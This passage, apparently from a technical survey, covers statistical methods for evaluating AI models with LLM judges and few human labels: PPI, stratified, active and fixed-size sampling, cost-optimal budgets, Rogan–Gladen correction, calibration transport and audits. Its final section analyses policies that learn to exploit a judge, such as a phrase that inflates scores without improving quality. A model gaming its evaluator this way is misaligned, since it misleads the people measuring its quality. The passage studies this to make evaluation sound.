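The standard deviations are unknown before labelling, so Fisch and colleagues estimate them from the judge's confidence. A poor estimate leaves the estimator unbiased but can waste labels. On a dataset of multilingual summaries, rated for whether the source document supported them, 300 human ratings used this way gave about as narrow an interval as 600 ratings alone. On AttributedQA, which tests whether a cited document supports an answer, PPI++ narrowed the interval by about 20% compared with labels alone,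 and stratification increased this to about 30%, raising the multiplier from about 1.6 to 2.

The team has to stratify the outputs before labeling them, so the method as described can't be applied to ratings already collected at random.

Stratification leaves much less for the other methods to improve. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using three datasets of human preferences between model answers and 19 question-answering systems from AttributedQA. They labelled a quarter of each pool, spread the labels proportionally over ten score bins, and took the weighted average of the human ratings without PPI correction. Sampling without score bins gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and nearly three times as high for one of the question-answering systems.

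Adding a correction on top of binning hardly helped. Even with the best possible λ for each bin, calculated from all the human labels, the mean squared error fell by only 1% to 5%. Outputs in the same narrow bin have almost the same judge score, so a correction based on that score can remove little of the remaining error. Curved corrections did no better.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling from score bins and a weighted human average, and adding complications only if they are shown to help. This is good advice for a team that hasn't begun labelling, because the method needs neither λ nor a model of the judge's errors. The number of bins should suit the number of labels, though. On one dataset with four task categories, ten bins per category made 40 strata. With 100 labels, 30 of the strata got only two labels each, and five bins per category gave a lower error.

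### How many outputs to label

So far, the number of labels has been given. A team with a fixed budget can also choose how to split it between human labels and judge scores. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) derive the best split in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*.

Suppose a human label costs c_h, a judge score costs c_g, and every output has the same probability p of getting a label. Let V be the variance of the gold labels and M the judge's mean squared error, E[(Y − F)²]. With T outputs,

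cost = T × (c_h × p + c_g)

variance = (1/T) × (V − M + M/p)

Multiplying the two cancels T:

cost × variance = c_h × p × (V − M) + c_g × M/p + terms without p

For a fixed budget, the lowest variance comes from the p that minimizes this product. Setting the derivative to zero gives

best p = √( (c_g/c_h) × M/(V − M) )

For a judge that costs 1% as much as a human, with M = 0.10 and V = 0.25, the best p is √(0.01 × 0.10/0.15) = 0.082, so humans should label about 8% of the outputs that the judge scores.

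With a budget equal to the price of 200 human labels, this means scoring about 2,180 outputs and labelling 178 of them. The standard error is 0.025, compared with 0.035 if the whole budget went to human labels. Matching that 0.025 with human labels alone would take about twice the budget. The exact labelling rate p isn't critical, since halving or doubling it raises the variance by only about 5%.

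The best human-labeling rate rises as the judge gets less accurate. When M reaches V × c_h/(c_h + c_g), which is 0.2475 here, the judge isn't worth its price and every output should get a human label. M includes the square of the judge's bias, so a judge with a large but constant bias can seem useless by this test. The team should use earlier data to remove the bias before applying the formula.

The best rate also depends heavily on the price of labels. The chatbot team's first judge has an M of about 0.124, and the variance of the labels is 0.225. If judge scores cost 0.1 cent and human labels cost 8.3 cents, the team should label about 12% of its outputs, not the 2% it chose. If oncologists label the outputs at $125 each, the best rate is about 0.3%.

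Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a cost-optimal version of active sampling. The probability that humans label an output is proportional to the judge's expected error on it, up to a threshold above which they label every output. The researchers tested both versions on the win rate of GPT-4 against Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena. Repeated evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced human labels, and a small fine-tuned Gemma model was the cheap judge. Active sampling reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget needed when using the Gemini evaluations alone.

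Choosing which outputs to label contributed little to that result, since uniform sampling at the best rate did almost as well. Active sampling clearly did better only when the data was restricted to the quarter of outputs where the judge was least uncertain and the quarter where it was most uncertain. An ideal rule that used the judge's true errors would often have done much better, so the weak point was the judge's estimate of its own uncertainty.

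A second difficulty is the *cold start*. The formula requires M and V, which the team can't know without labels. In the Arena test, Angelopoulos and colleagues took them from comparisons between other models. When no such data exist, they label all of the first 200 outputs and estimate M and V from those. A win rate has a variance of at most 0.25, so 100 labels are enough for a typical error of 5 percentage points. A team that needs no more precision than that would use more labels on the cold start than on the whole evaluation. Starting without data is therefore worthwhile only if the team needs much more precise estimates or can reuse M and V in later evaluations.

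### When the judge is confident and wrong

Active sampling is most dangerous when the judge is confident about outputs it has scored wrongly. These outputs get a very low labelling probability, so humans rarely label them, and when they do, the judge's error gets a very large weight. Training a policy against the judge makes such outputs more common.

Suppose the chatbot team's judge is nearly certain about 8,160 of the 10,200 outputs, and the team gives each of these a labelling probability of 0.1%. About 8 of the 200 labels go to them and 192 to the rest. The judge is right about most of the 8,160, but it gives a score of almost 1 to 306 outputs (3% of the total) that humans would reject.

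In about 74% of repetitions, none of the 306 gets a label. The estimate is then about 3 points too high, with a margin of error of only 1.6 points, because the sample contains no sign of the problem. In about 23% of repetitions, exactly one gets a label. Its error of −1 is multiplied by 1,000, which lowers the estimate by 1,000/10,200, or 9.8 points, leaving it almost 7 points too low, with a margin of about 19 points. The estimator is unbiased because the frequent small errors and the rarer large ones average out to zero, but the team will get only one estimate.

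The table compares this rule with three others that use the same number of labels. It assumes a typical judge error of 0.5 on the 2,040 uncertain outputs.

| Rule | π(x), confident | π(x), uncertain | Weight of a confident error | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's confidence | 0.1% | 9.4% | 1,000 | 5.5 |
| Half confidence, half uniform | 1.0% | 5.7% | 97 | 1.96 |
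| Uniform | 2.0% | 2.0% | 51 | 2.04 |
| Best possible | 1.5% | 3.8% | 67 | 1.84 |

Sampling too uniformly loses little precision here, since even the best possible rule is only 10% more precise than uniform sampling. Trusting the judge's confidence when choosing outputs to label makes the standard error nearly three times as large.

Liu and colleagues found a real case among the AttributedQA systems, where the judge gave the top tenth of one system's answers scores of almost 1 but humans accepted only 77% of them. Allocating labels by the judge's confidence cut this bin's labels from 25 to 5. The bin's contribution to the variance grew about sixfold, and the system's overall mean squared error rose by 72%. For another system, the same rule moved labels away from five bins in which every human label was the same, and the error fell by half. Across the 19 systems, the rule helped 13 and hurt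 6.

Artificially raising the judge's confidence increased the error in 26 of the 27 tests, including those on preference data, while lowering it reduced the error in 20. A team that allocates labels by confidence should therefore probably lower the judge's confidence first.

The simplest safeguard is a floor on π(x). With a minimum of 1%, no error can have a weight above 100. Another is to mix the rule with uniform sampling, as Zrnic and Candès do:

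π(x) used = (1 − τ) × π(x) + τ × n/T

Their default is τ = 0.5 when labels arrive one at a time. In the example, this caps the weights at 102. If the team has past labels, it can instead pick the τ that minimizes the average of (Y − F)²/π(x) on those data.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) choose the mixture more carefully. They label a first batch in full, use it to estimate the judge's squared error on each output, and calculate the variance each mixture would give. They usually mix the two probabilities by multiplying π(x)^(1 − ρ) by (n/T)^ρ and rescaling the result to fit the budget. This worked better in their tests than a weighted average.

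The error estimates can be wrong too, and if the team also used them to set π(x), the variance calculated from them would be lowest with no mixing. Li and colleagues therefore find the highest variance possible for each mixture if the estimates are off by up to a set amount, and choose the mixture for which this worst case is lowest. Allowing for larger mistakes moves the rule towards uniform sampling, because an underestimated error increases the variance most where π(x) is small.

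They prove that if the team can estimate the best mixture accurately, the result is never worse in large samples than either active or uniform sampling. In three text-annotation tasks, they set π(x) from GPT-4o's stated confidence in its answers. Ordinary active sampling often gave wide intervals, while the robust version was essentially never worse than uniform sampling and sometimes much better. The team still has to choose the allowance for mistakes, and a bad choice can make the rule too uniform or not uniform enough.

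Uniform sampling is a weak baseline, however. When Liu and colleagues adapted the robust method to AttributedQA, it beat uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems but beat the simple weighted average over score bins for only four. They also used a first batch of labels to decide how many more each bin should get. When they pulled these allocations towards the ones based on scores alone, the error was lower for 17 of the 19 systems than with scores alone. But the first batch both influenced which outputs were labelled next and counted in the final estimate, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

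### A fixed number of labels

If each output is drawn independently, the number of labels is random. The chatbot team expects 200, but with uniform probabilities the standard deviation is 14, so it could easily get 185 or 220. That is awkward if the team has hired raters for a fixed number of hours.

It also adds noise, because the active estimate divides the total of the labelled errors by the expected number of labels. If the judge is biased, a few extra labels therefore make the correction too large. With a bias of 9 points and 14 extra labels, the correction is too large by 0.6 points. At that bias, the added noise raises the standard error only from 2.4 to 2.5 points, but with a bias of 30 points the standard error would be 3.2.

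Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, remove this noise with *conditional Poisson sampling*, a method from survey statistics. In the simplest version, the program repeats the whole set of random draws until it selects exactly 200 outputs. Discarding the other sets would slightly change each output's chance of selection, so the program first adjusts the draw probabilities to compensate. They prove that in large samples the variance is never higher than with independent draws. The two variances are equal if the judge's errors, weighted by 1 − π(x), average to zero.

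On the datasets that Zrnic and Candès used, fixing the number of human labels made no significant difference to the error. Skalnes and Oberst attribute this to a weighted average of the prediction errors that was close to zero. That average can be close to zero even when predictions are wrong on average. The income model's predictions were 19% too low, yet fixing the number barely changed the error in estimating the relationship between age and income. When Skalnes and Oberst deliberately made the approval predictions too high, fixing the number reduced the typical error by 16% for Biden and 13% for Trump.

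Fixing the number of labels doesn't protect against badly chosen probabilities. The altered model predicted 65% approval for Trump when the truth was 30%, and labelling according to its confidence gave a typical error 86% larger than that of simple random sampling. The paper recommends random sampling in such cases, or a different model for setting π(x). The team could, for example, use its main judge for F and a simpler model of the judge's errors for π(x) without biasing the estimate.

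### Choosing which models to compare

On a leaderboard built from human votes, the organizers choose which two models each voter sees. They often choose adaptively, showing closely ranked or newly added models more than others. This puts the extra votes where they are most useful, but the resulting sample isn't random.

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend PPI to this setting in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. They divide each vote's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair at that moment, and they add the judge's predicted votes with a separate λ for each pair. Without the division, frequently shown pairs would have too much influence, and if the Bradley–Terry model didn't describe the votes exactly, the ranking would depend on which pairs the organizers showed more often, even with unlimited votes.

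The weights can become unstable here too, because there are so many pairs. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so an even split gives each pair a probability of about 0.5%. If the organizers let a pair's probability fall to half of that, each of its votes gets a weight of 380. Sargent and colleagues therefore require a minimum probability for every pair. The minimum can be lower when the judge is good, because the weights then magnify smaller errors. In synthetic experiments, this let the organizers choose expensive comparisons less often, cutting costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

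The minimum can't fall to zero, however good the judge is. Two people may prefer different answers to the same prompt, and no judge can predict that part of a vote. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's probability shrinks towards zero, the error of any well-behaved estimator of its win rate can't shrink at the usual rate of one over the square root of the total number of votes.

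## Comparing models and carrying labels over between them

Teams usually want to compare two policies, such as last week's chatbot and today's. The straightforward method is to compute a PPI estimate for each policy from its own labels and subtract one from the other.

The chatbot in the earlier example is now last week's version. The judge's average score over its pool was 0.78, but the judge scored the labelled outputs 0.09 too high on average, so the estimate was 0.69. Today's version writes longer answers, and the judge gives longer answers higher scores. Its pool average is 0.82, but the judge scored 200 labelled outputs from this version 0.15 too high on average, so the estimate is 0.67. The new version is 4 points ahead on raw scores but 2 points behind after correction.

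The two estimates come from different outputs, so their variances add. If each has a standard error of 0.0242, the difference has a standard error of 0.034, and its 95% interval runs from −8.7 to +4.7 points. The team can't yet tell which chatbot is better. The raw scores would have given an interval of 3.2 to 4.8 points in favour of the new chatbot.

### Pairing the prompts

The team can often narrow the interval by having both chatbots answer the same prompts. Humans then rate both answers to 200 of them. For each prompt, the team subtracts the old answer's gold label from the new one's, does the same with the proxy scores, and uses the two differences as Y and F in the ordinary formula. With n and N now counting prompts,

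variance = Var(label difference − score difference)/n + Var(score difference)/N

This helps if the judge makes similar errors on both answers to a prompt, for instance because it misreads the question. With a correlation of 0.4 between those errors, the standard error falls from 3.4 to about 2.7 points for the same 400 ratings. A margin of error of 2 points would still require about 1,460 prompts.

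The correlation between the ratings themselves poorly predicts this gain. If a hard prompt gets two bad answers and the judge scores both low, the scores already account for the difficulty and pairing adds little. Fiedler also recommends pairing for other corrected estimates, and notes that a team using the bootstrap should resample whole prompts to keep the pairs together.

### Why one rectifier for both policies fails

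The team might compute a single rectifier from all 400 labelled outputs. In the example it would be −0.12, the average of −0.09 and −0.15. The estimates would then be 0.66 for the old chatbot and 0.70 for the new one, which puts the new one 4 points ahead again. Adding the same number to both pool averages doesn't change the difference between them, so this lead is the same as in the judge's raw scores, and the 400 human ratings have no effect on it.

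Mozer derives the general result for randomized trials, where the two arms take the place of the policies. Write δ₀ and δ₁ for the average of Y − F under the old and new policies, μ₀ and μ₁ for the true averages, and r for the pooled rectifier. The judge's average for a policy is μ − δ in expectation, so the expected difference is

(μ₁ − δ₁ + r) − (μ₀ − δ₀ + r) = (μ₁ − μ₀) + (δ₀ − δ₁)

The bias is δ₀ − δ₁, here −0.09 + 0.15 = 0.06. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce it, because that only makes the estimate of r more precise, and r cancels. Using a separate rectifier for each policy removes the bias. Sharing λ between the policies adds no bias, since each policy's correction averages to zero whatever λ is.

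Another shortcut is to average over all outputs, using the human rating where there is one and the judge's score everywhere else. If the team labels the same share f of each policy's outputs, Mozer's formula gives a bias of (1 − f)(δ₀ − δ₁). With 200 labels among 10,200 outputs, the bias is 98% of the full 6 points.

Mozer suggests comparing the judge's errors between the two groups as an early warning. This check is useful, but errors that look similar aren't enough reason to pool the rectifiers. In the example, the errors differ by 0.06 with a standard error of 0.034. That difference isn't significant at the usual threshold, but it is large enough to reverse the ranking.

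### Three ways to correct a new policy's scores

A team that trains a new version every week would need 200 fresh ratings every week, so it will be tempted to reuse the old ones. It can do so only if a correction learned on one policy's outputs still holds on another's, a condition called *transport*.

Fresh labels need no transport. The team estimates the judge's errors on the policy it is evaluating, and nothing has to carry over.

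A *calibration function* maps a proxy score to the expected gold label. The team fits it to the old policy's labels, applies it to every score in the new policy's pool, and averages the results. This assumes that the new policy's outputs with a given score are as good, on average, as the old policy's outputs with that score.

The third method works for judges that pass or fail each output. It uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of acceptable outputs it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of unacceptable outputs it fails. If a share θ of the outputs is acceptable, the judge's pass rate is

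pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee and colleagues adapted the Rogan–Gladen correction to AI judges. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, an observed pass rate of 0.62 gives a corrected estimate of (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.60. To reuse old labels for this correction, the team must assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the new policy.

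These assumptions conflict. Suppose the old policy is the one just described, with 60% acceptable outputs and a pass rate of 62%. Of every 100 outputs, the judge passes 54 acceptable and 8 unacceptable ones, and fails 6 acceptable and 32 unacceptable ones. It passes 76% of the new policy's outputs. With only the old labels, the team could get any of these estimates:

| Carried over from the old policy | Estimate for the new policy |
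| --- | --- |
| Acceptance among passed (87%) and failed (16%) outputs | 0.70 |
| The judge's average error (2 points too high) | 0.74 |
| Sensitivity (0.9) and specificity (0.8) | 0.80 |

All three methods start from 0.60 and multiply the 14-point rise in the pass rate by a fixed factor, which is 0.71 in the first row, 1 in the second and 1.43 in the third.

The first row is right if the "new policy" is the old one with some of the outputs the judge failed removed. That changes how often each verdict occurs, but not how likely an output with a given verdict is to be acceptable. The last row is right if the new policy produces acceptable answers more often and the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is acceptable. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator remains valid in that case. The judge passes 76% of outputs in both cases, so we can't tell from its verdicts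 which row is right.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this in general. Without further assumptions, no procedure that has only old labels and unlabelled new outputs can guarantee calibrated scores on the new outputs.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested one side of the conflict on 9,999 human preferences between pairs of answers. They varied the share of positive labels in the calibration data and kept the test data at about 51% positive. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within 0.007 of the truth on average. The calibration function's estimate was 0.14 too low when 30% of the calibration labels were positive, and 0.14 too high when 70% were. When the calibration and test shares matched, the calibration function was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.009 against 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen.

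### PPI against error-rate correction

If the team has labels from the policy it is evaluating, it can use either PPI or error-rate correction, and the two differ only in precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any judge that is better than chance but not perfect, plain PPI has a lower variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Power-tuned PPI reduces the variance further.

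An identity that Fiedler derives explains the gap. Write J for sensitivity + specificity − 1, a measure of judge quality known as *Youden's J*. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is then

average of Y over the labelled sample + (1/J) × (pool pass rate − labelled pass rate)

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is the power-tuned formula with λ fixed at 1/J, which is 1.43 in the example. With 200 labels and a pool of 10,000, the best λ is 0.70. The judge stops reducing the standard error at twice the best λ, or 1.40, so 1.43 is slightly too high. The standard error is 3.5 points with the labels alone and very slightly more with Rogan–Gladen, compared with 2.7 for plain PPI and 2.5 for power-tuned PPI.

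With a large pool, substituting λ = 1/J into the variance formula gives the power-tuned variance divided by ρ². If a judge's ρ² is 0.4, error-rate correction therefore needs two and a half times as many labels as power-tuned PPI for the same variance. The correction has lower variance than the labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. Under the conditions of Dorner and colleagues' limit, ρ² is never above one half for a judge that is no more accurate than the policy.

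The Rogan–Gladen method uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. This is necessary when the labels come from another policy, but when they come from the policy being evaluated, it wastes the direct evidence of quality, which is how many of the labelled outputs humans accepted. Chen and colleagues show that a *maximum likelihood* estimate, which finds the acceptance rate and error rates that best fit all the data together, uses both kinds of evidence and matches power-tuned PPI in large samples.

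They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 votes, of which the methods could see a random tenth. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Width of the interval for the win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Power-tuned PPI | 0.27–0.30 |
| Plain PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
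| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals excluded almost none of the possible win rates, which range from 0 to 1. But these judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 41 to 49 visible votes alone would have given an ordinary 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The comparison therefore shows that error-rate correction works poorly with a weak judge, but it doesn't show that PPI made these judges worth using.

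Modelling the error rates can still be useful. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum likelihood but restricts the judge's error rates to ranges estimated from the labels, accepting some bias to reduce variance. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other unstratified methods. A version that stratifies by the judge's confidence lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the best competitor, with the largest gains when labels were fewest.

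*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and the judge flags 80% of failures and 10% of good outputs. At a failure rate of exactly 5%, it would flag 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5% of outputs. The model passes if the judge flags clearly fewer than that, after allowing for the uncertainty in both error rates. The test detects safe models less often than PPI does, which Feng and colleagues accept because the error rates show what kind of mistakes the judge makes. But a team can calculate those error rates from its labelled sample and still use PPI for the estimate.

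### Borrowed error rates

Error-rate correction is most attractive when the labels come from an earlier policy, because the new policy then needs no human ratings, but this is also when it is most dangerous. Suppose the new policy has the same true rate as the old one, 0.60, but its mistakes are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while its sensitivity stays at 0.9. The judge passes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of the outputs. Using the old error rates, the team corrects this to (0.74 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.77, which increases the overestimate from 14 points to 17.

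Fiedler gives the general formula, in which each change is the new policy's rate minus the borrowed one:

bias = (θ × change in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × change in specificity) / J

Here the bias is 0.4 × 0.3/0.7 = 0.17, or 17 points. Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch, so with a J of 0.2 the same drop in specificity would give a bias of 60 points. Fiedler shows that PPI can't avoid this by borrowing labels in the same way. If the two policies share only the judge's error rates, the only λ that removes the bias is 1/J, which turns PPI into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

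A test with real models gave some badly wrong comparisons. Fiedler had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and asked AI judges whether each model's reasoning led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the gold labels. The error rates came from Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma its challenger. The PPI++ estimates used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen were:

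| Method | Maths (points) | Biology (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Error rates borrowed from Qwen | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Borrowing the error rates turned a small lead for Gemma into a huge and apparently certain deficit. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval excluded the true difference. Fiedler randomly split the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets only once, so an unlucky split may partly explain the miss.

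The maths result is more worrying because the obvious check did not reveal a problem. The difference in J between the two models was −0.12, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.02, which includes zero. But sensitivity and specificity were both 6 points lower for Gemma, which by the formula is enough to make its estimated accuracy about 5 points too low. An error of that size determines which of two nearly tied models appears better. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals, but treats a good result as showing only that the check found no problem.

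### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan propose testing transport for each policy before relying on it. They had five policies answer the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy instructed to give confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-5 rated every answer, and its ratings stood in for the gold labels. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.

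They used *isotonic regression* to fit the calibration function to GPT-5's ratings of some of the base policy's answers. This method finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down, so a higher judge score can never mean a lower expected rating. A second version first combined the judge's score with the length of the answer, to correct for a judge that favours longer answers. Averaged over all sample sizes, this version put 94.4% of policy pairs in the right order, compared with 91.8% for the curve without length and 90.9% for the raw scores. Calibration improved the estimated values much more than their order, reducing the typical error by about 70%.

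The *mean-residual audit* then checks each of the other policies. The team gets gold labels for a small random sample of the policy's outputs, subtracts the calibrated score from each label, and tests whether the average difference is zero. A zero average difference would mean that the average calibrated score equals the policy's true average. Landesberg and Narayan had four policies to test, so they tested each at a significance level of 0.05/4 = 0.0125.

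Three policies passed. The deliberately unhelpful one failed because its calibrated scores were too high by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge gave its answers the same scores as much better answers from the base policy. The unhelpful policy still ranked last, but under Landesberg and Narayan's rule, a team doesn't report a quality level for a policy that fails unless it recalibrates with that policy's own labels.

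They also measured how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true average:

| Interval | Coverage |
| --- | --- |
| Raw judge scores | 0% |
| Calibrated scores, treating the curve as exact | 15–52% |
| Calibrated scores, allowing for the curve's uncertainty | 70–89% |
| The same with a residual correction, refitting the curve to each resample | 93–99% |

The second row is low because it leaves out the uncertainty in the curve. With 1,000 prompts, 5% of them labeled, that uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the total variance. The last row adds the average difference between labels and calibrated scores, as PPI does.

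These coverage figures leave out the unhelpful policy, so they describe only policies for which transport holds. The experiment may also overstate how well the method works, because the judge and the stand-in for the gold labels are both OpenAI models, and a calibration function probably carries over more easily between two related models than between a model and human raters.

The savings depend on what a label costs. With 250 GPT-5 labels, all from the base policy, the method ordered 99% of policy pairs correctly for about $4, compared with $55 for rating everything with GPT-5. The $4 excludes the audits, for which Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. Auditing the other four policies would take 200 to 800 more labels, so the total would be roughly two to four times as high. If the labels came from human experts, they would account for nearly all of the cost, and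 most of the saving from reuse would be lost.

### What a small audit can miss

A shift of 31 points is easy to find. Suppose the differences between label and calibrated score have a standard deviation of 0.34, as in the chatbot example. At the 0.0125 level, the chance that an audit detects a shift is:

| True shift | 50 labels | 200 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 7% | 34% |
| 10 points | 34% | 95% |
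| 31 points | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Detecting a 5-point shift with 80% probability would take about 520 labels per policy. In most comparisons between successive versions of a model, the versions differ by only a few points, so an audit of the recommended size will usually miss a policy's bias even when it is large enough to change the conclusion.

Afrin and Shihab reached a similar result for transport between tasks. They fitted recalibration curves on one kind of task, such as mathematics or summarization, and applied them to another, with 13 judges and 1,176 transfers. They also built a test that rejects a curve only when the labels prove that it is miscalibrated on the new task. Even with 1,024 labels, its power was only 0.13. They stress that a curve should not be considered approved just because the test fails to reject it. Using the labels to recalibrate worked much better.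 A one-parameter curve fitted to 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a two-parameter curve carried over from the old task.

The same reasoning applies to the mean-residual audit, because its labels are already enough for a PPI estimate. Suppose the average calibrated score for a new policy is 0.74, and 100 audit labels are 0.06 lower than the calibrated scores on average, with a standard error of 0.034. The policy passes the audit, and the team reports 0.74. If the team instead added the −0.06 to the average score, it would get 0.68 with a margin of about 7 points. This is plain PPI with the calibrated score as the proxy, and the interval is valid whether or not the calibration function carries over to the new policy. Landesberg and Narayan mention this correction but advise against it by default because it fixes only the average, which is a weak objection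 when the average is what the team wants to know.

In this approach, the team can still use the old labels to fit the calibration function and then correct it with the new labels, as Emmenegger and colleagues do across tasks.

Reusing a calibration function without any new labels is defensible mainly for rough screening, such as picking five promising variants out of fifty. Landesberg and Narayan also allow teams to postpone the audit for exploratory rankings. But a judge biased towards one variant's style can rank that variant too high, so the team should label outputs from the finalists before choosing between them.

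An audit can also pass because errors cancel. If the calibrated scores are 10 points too high for long answers and 10 points too low for short ones, the errors average to zero for a policy that writes equal numbers of each. If the next policy writes mostly long answers, its average score will be too high. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the errors separately in each tenth of the score range, but with 200 labels each tenth has only 20, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points.

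A new policy may also get scores higher than any in the calibration data. Isotonic regression gives all of these scores the value at the end of the curve, whatever their true quality. This problem can be detected without labels, and Landesberg and Narayan treat it as a warning when more than 5% of scores fall outside the original range.

Finally, an audit applies only to one policy and one version of the judge, and an update to either can make it invalid. Landesberg and Narayan found a particular risk when a model judges its own work. On programming problems with automatic tests, GPT-4o-mini's calibrated scores for its own code were 6.5 points too high.

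## What optimization does to the proxy's correlation with gold quality

Training a policy against a proxy widens the average gap between F and Y, because the policy learns to produce outputs that the proxy overrates. PPI can correct for this gap, however large it is, using fresh labels on the current policy's outputs. Training can also lower the squared correlation ρ², in which case the proxy saves fewer labels. Fresh labels can be used to measure this drop but not to reverse it. Labels from an earlier policy are unreliable for correcting the gap or measuring the correlation, since they reflect the old values of both.

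Either effect can occur without the other. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that optimizing against a proxy does no harm if the proxy overrates every output by the same amount, however large.

### Selection with harmless errors

*Best-of-n selection*, the simplest kind of optimization to analyze, draws k outputs from the policy for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose F = Y + error, where Y and the error are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1) for every prompt. Before selection, Var(F) is 2 and Cov(Y, F) is 1, so ρ² is 0.5. With a large pool of proxy-scored outputs, each human label then gives as much precision as two labels would without the proxy.

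Now let k be 16. The highest of 16 standard normal draws has a mean of 1.766 and a variance of 0.295. F has a standard deviation of √2, so for the outputs that the policy keeps,

mean of F = √2 × 1.766 = 2.50

Var(F) = 2 × 0.295 = 0.59

Half of the original variance in F came from Y, so outputs with a score of F have an average quality of F/2, with a variance of 0.5 around that average. This is still true of the kept outputs, because the selection used nothing except F. Therefore

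mean of Y = 2.50/2 = 1.25

Var(Y) = 0.59/4 + 0.5 = 0.65

Cov(Y, F) = 0.59/2 = 0.295

ρ² = 0.295² / (0.65 × 0.59) = 0.23

The multiplier falls from 2 to 1.3, and the average gap between F and Y rises from 0 to 1.25. The old rectifier was zero, so a team that reused it would report a quality of 2.50 when the true value is 1.25. A team that had instead fitted a regression line to the old labels would have found Y = F/2, which gives the correct value.

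The fall in ρ² does not make the power-tuned estimate less precise here. With a large pool, the variance of that estimate is the variance of Y around the regression line, divided by n. This is 0.5/n both before and after selection, so 200 labels still give a standard error of 0.05. The standard error of the labels-only estimate fell from 0.071 to 0.057, because the kept outputs differ less in quality. The proxy now saves fewer labels because selection has already removed much of the variation that the proxy could explain.

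### Selection with rare exploits

Old regression lines fail when the proxy has a flaw that few of the original outputs trigger. Suppose that one output in 1,000 contains some phrase that adds 10 to its proxy score and nothing to its quality. A sample of 200 labels from the original policy contains no such output 82% of the time, and the team would then still expect Y = F/2. The table shows how selection changes the outputs:

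| k | Kept outputs with the phrase | Average F | Average Y | Old line's estimate of Y | Correlation of F and Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.6 | 1.23 | 1.3 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.2 | 1.61 | 2.1 | −0.37 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.3 | 0.97 | 4.1 | −0.53 |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 12.1 | 1.06 | 6.1 | 0.53 |

At k = 16, a few outputs with extremely high scores and ordinary quality remove most of the correlation. At k = 1,000, the outputs with the phrase have higher scores than the others but lower quality, so the correlation is negative. By k = 10,000, almost every kept output contains the phrase, and the correlation is positive again.

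Heavy-tailed errors cause a similar problem. Extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, so an extremely high score is more likely to come from a large error than from exceptional quality. A curve fitted to a vast number of old labels would show this and would still apply after selection, but a team with 200 labels has almost none in the range of the new scores.

Training can make even a perfect curve wrong, because it changes the outputs instead of choosing among those the old policy produced. Suppose the policy in the harmless example learns to end every answer with a sentence that adds 2 to the score and nothing to the quality. The correlation stays the same, but outputs with any given score are now 1 point worse than before, and no number of old labels would reveal the drop.

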